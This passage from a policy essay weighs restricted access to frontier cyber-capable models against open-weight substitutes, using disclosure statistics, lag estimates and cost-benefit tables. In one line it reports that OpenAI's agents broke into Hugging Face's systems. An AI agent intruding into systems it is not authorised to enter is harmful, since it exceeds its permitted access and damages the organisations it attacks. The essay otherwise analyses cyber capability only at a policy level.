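Mosk measured one part of this gap. He compared public records of software flaws for 13 large US firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with those for Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer to fix reported flaws. The excluded firms include Huawei and Lenovo, which sell equipment around the world, so their undiscovered flaws also expose people in countries that Anthropic serves.

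The true effect of access may be smaller, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. The gain shrinks to about 40% when the firms are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to a summary of the paper reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because Glasswing then expanded to organisations whose names Anthropic kept private.

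Independent researchers also lacked access to Mythos Preview, and many of them earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Firms outside the programme got some of the benefit because skilled researchers had more time for their software. Mosk's counts don't show whether the researchers earned as much as before.

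Academic researchers often have to modify a model to study it, which a provider's hosted service seldom allows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Small companies also have less contact with the leading providers. Just Security points out that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Foreign customers also risk having a government cut off a model they already use. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the June directive on Claude Fable 5 may be the first of several such measures. Lawyers at HSF Kramer (2026) ask how voluntary the US review of new models can be after that directive. A foreign hospital that relies on a US model for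 defence now needs a second supplier, even if the government never issues another directive.

The experience of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, shows why a second supplier can matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese provider Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A two-week application for trusted access would have been no use during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

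### What selected defenders do with the time

The case for unequal access to Mythos Preview is that companies and people without it still benefit from the repairs. If Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it, every customer who installs the update is safer. This works best for widely used software and does little for a small firm whose weakest point is a program that only its own staff maintain.

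Mosk looked for signs that attackers had used the extra disclosures and found none. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. Much of that fall comes from the increase in disclosures. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the exploited share falls by 55% even if defenders prevent no attacks. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it didn't rise even though attackers had far more published flaws to choose from. Flaws that attackers were already using before anyone disclosed them also became a smaller share of the total, which is consistent with defenders finding flaws first.

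A vendor's fix protects nobody until users install it, and Mosk's data don't cover installation. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that an open-weight model can turn a published fix into a working attack before the update reaches users. The people who write the fixes can also run out of time. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) cites reports that emergency security teams were under strain during "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in October 2026. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now patching. Volunteer open-source projects have fewer people to add, and they had fixed only 14% of the severe flaws in Anthropic's early count. A few months' head start may therefore be much too short for them, even if it is enough for Microsoft.

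### How soon a substitute arrives

How long a restriction stays useful depends on when attackers can download a comparable model. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. To judge that claim, a provider needs to know how far open models trail restricted ones, which several groups have estimated.

The general estimates come from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an earlier estimate of three months. For cyber tasks, UK AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across several subjects.

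| Source | Date | What it covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI (UK) | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

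The rows shouldn't be read as a trend, because each group used its own tests. UK AISI did find that the lag on its own tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. But all these lags compare providers, so they have the weaknesses of any such comparison. The two government centres disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 8 months behind in the US tests and 5 months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks. On UK AISI's longest attack simulation, the same model did worse than a mid-range Anthropic model released 7 months earlier. UK AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

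Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's capability index gives Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models in May, a range of 148 to 159 and GPT-5.5 a range of 155 to 166. These ranges are wide enough to overlap, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller or larger than the gap between their central estimates.

yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level open models have now. A provider wants to know when open models will reach the level of its newest model, and that time can differ from the lag. In Epoch AI's figures, the four-month lag went with a gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

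An unusually strong model can stay ahead for longer. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its April launch, between March and June 2027. This projection is rough, but summer test results also suggest that Uren's conclusion came too early. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3, a stronger open model, scored 32% on ExploitBench according to NIST, while Mosk reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview on the same test.

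Models behind weaker restrictions have a smaller lead over open models. In November, Mediafax described a test that the evaluation company Vals ran on two simulated corporate networks. GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model completed 73%. On the harder network, GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on the same test, also says that Vals' chief executive thinks access limits may work less well than developers hoped. He may be right about GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval, could be further ahead of DeepSeek.

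A cheaper model can make up for part of a gap in skill because an attacker can run it more times. UK AISI estimates that a long cyber range run cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 would succeed is 76%. Repetition doesn't help if the model can't do one of the necessary steps at all.

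### When a restriction stops paying

Suppose a restriction on a cyber model costs 2 units a month, including refused work and lost sales. For the first four months, it prevents 5 units of harm a month. Then a comparable open model appears, and the restriction prevents only 1 unit a month, because most attackers switch to the open model and only the least skilled or least determined give up.

| Restriction ends after | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
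|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 months | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 12 months | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 16 months | 32 | 32 | 0 |

The restriction has a net gain of 3 units a month at first and a net loss of 1 unit a month after the substitute arrives, so the best time to end it is after four months. A provider that reviewed it only once a year could easily miss this, because it would see 28 units of harm prevented at a cost of 24. It would then keep the restriction, despite a net loss in each of the last eight months.

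The provider won't know in advance when the substitute will arrive. If it takes seven months, ending the restriction after four gives up 9 units of benefit. If it takes four months, keeping the restriction for seven loses only 3 units. With these numbers, the restriction is worth keeping for another month as long as the chance that no substitute has arrived is above 25%. The estimates of 4 to 7 months are therefore good enough to set a date for the first review, but too uncertain to justify ending a restriction automatically.

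Setting up the restriction also costs money. If building a vetting programme cost 10 units, four months of benefit would produce a net gain of 2 units, while three months would produce a net loss of 1. A provider that expects a very short lead might do better to spend the money on helping people patch.

Even a short restriction can be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws. If selected defenders' fixes during the four months prevent half a unit of harm a month for the next year, that adds 6 units to the restriction's benefit, even if the provider has since lifted it. A provider should therefore judge a head start largely by how many flaws people fix during it.

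### Whether large companies gain from restrictions

Critics suspect that the leading US companies support restrictions because the restrictions hurt cheaper rivals. *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accuses Anthropic and its allies of seeking rules that protect one or two leaders and block newcomers. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of the same outcome, which economists call regulatory capture.

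OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models by July 2026, according to Axios, and both have a commercial motive to do so. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI has also complained about distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Supporters of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models whose developers never did it.

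But the large companies disagree with each other. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others signed a letter against broad limits on open weights. The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs these models. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei said three days later that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on capability and the risk of misuse. OpenAI has an open-weight model and says that progress in Chinese models is not an argument against openness.

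The charge also fits some restrictions better than others, and a company's motives deserve much more suspicion when it asks the government to restrict somebody else's model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it gave up sales of its own product. The suspension of Fable 5 helped its rivals. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any enterprise could run without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review doesn't appear to cover open models so far, so its burden falls on the closed providers.

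A rule that applies to every company can still favour large ones. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. If each test cost $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit, two a year would cost 12% of revenue for a company with $5 million in annual revenue and less than 0.001% for Anthropic. Anthropic can gain from the tests even if it sincerely wants them. Lawmakers could avoid much of this effect by applying the rule only to models with a dangerous ability and helping small developers pay.

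The argument about open weights doesn't depend on anyone's motives. UK AISI, which sells no models, also warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates an irreversible risk of misuse, though it lists the benefits of open models too. Whether a particular model is dangerous enough to withhold is a separate question, which a competitor of its developer shouldn't decide.

### Rules that limit self-interest

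Published criteria make it harder to aim a restriction at a rival if they are based on dangerous abilities rather than on a country or type of licence. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed standards for its own models.

Applicants for trusted access also need a way to challenge a refusal. If a provider turns down a small firm that writes hospital software, it could explain why and let the firm appeal within two weeks to someone who had no part in the first decision. An organisation under attack would need a faster route, perhaps a day's access under close monitoring. The provider could also publish its approval rates by size of organisation and by country. A low rate for small firms wouldn't prove favouritism, because their security may be weaker,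 but the provider would have to explain it.

Expiry dates help prevent restrictions from outlasting their purpose. A provider could set the first date at four months and extend the restriction only if it can show that no comparable unrestricted model exists. Any extension should be short, because the next open model may appear within weeks. Ending a restriction on hosted use shouldn't by itself allow the provider to publish the weights.

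An outside reviewer should check the evidence for each extension of a restriction. The reviewer only has to find out whether attackers could get the same help from a model they can download, which doesn't require ranking providers. At UK AISI's prices, model use for 42 long runs with each of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 would cost about $5,500, which is little compared with the cost of a restriction that lasts months too long. To keep reviewers independent, a government could charge all the large providers a fee and assign the reviewers itself.
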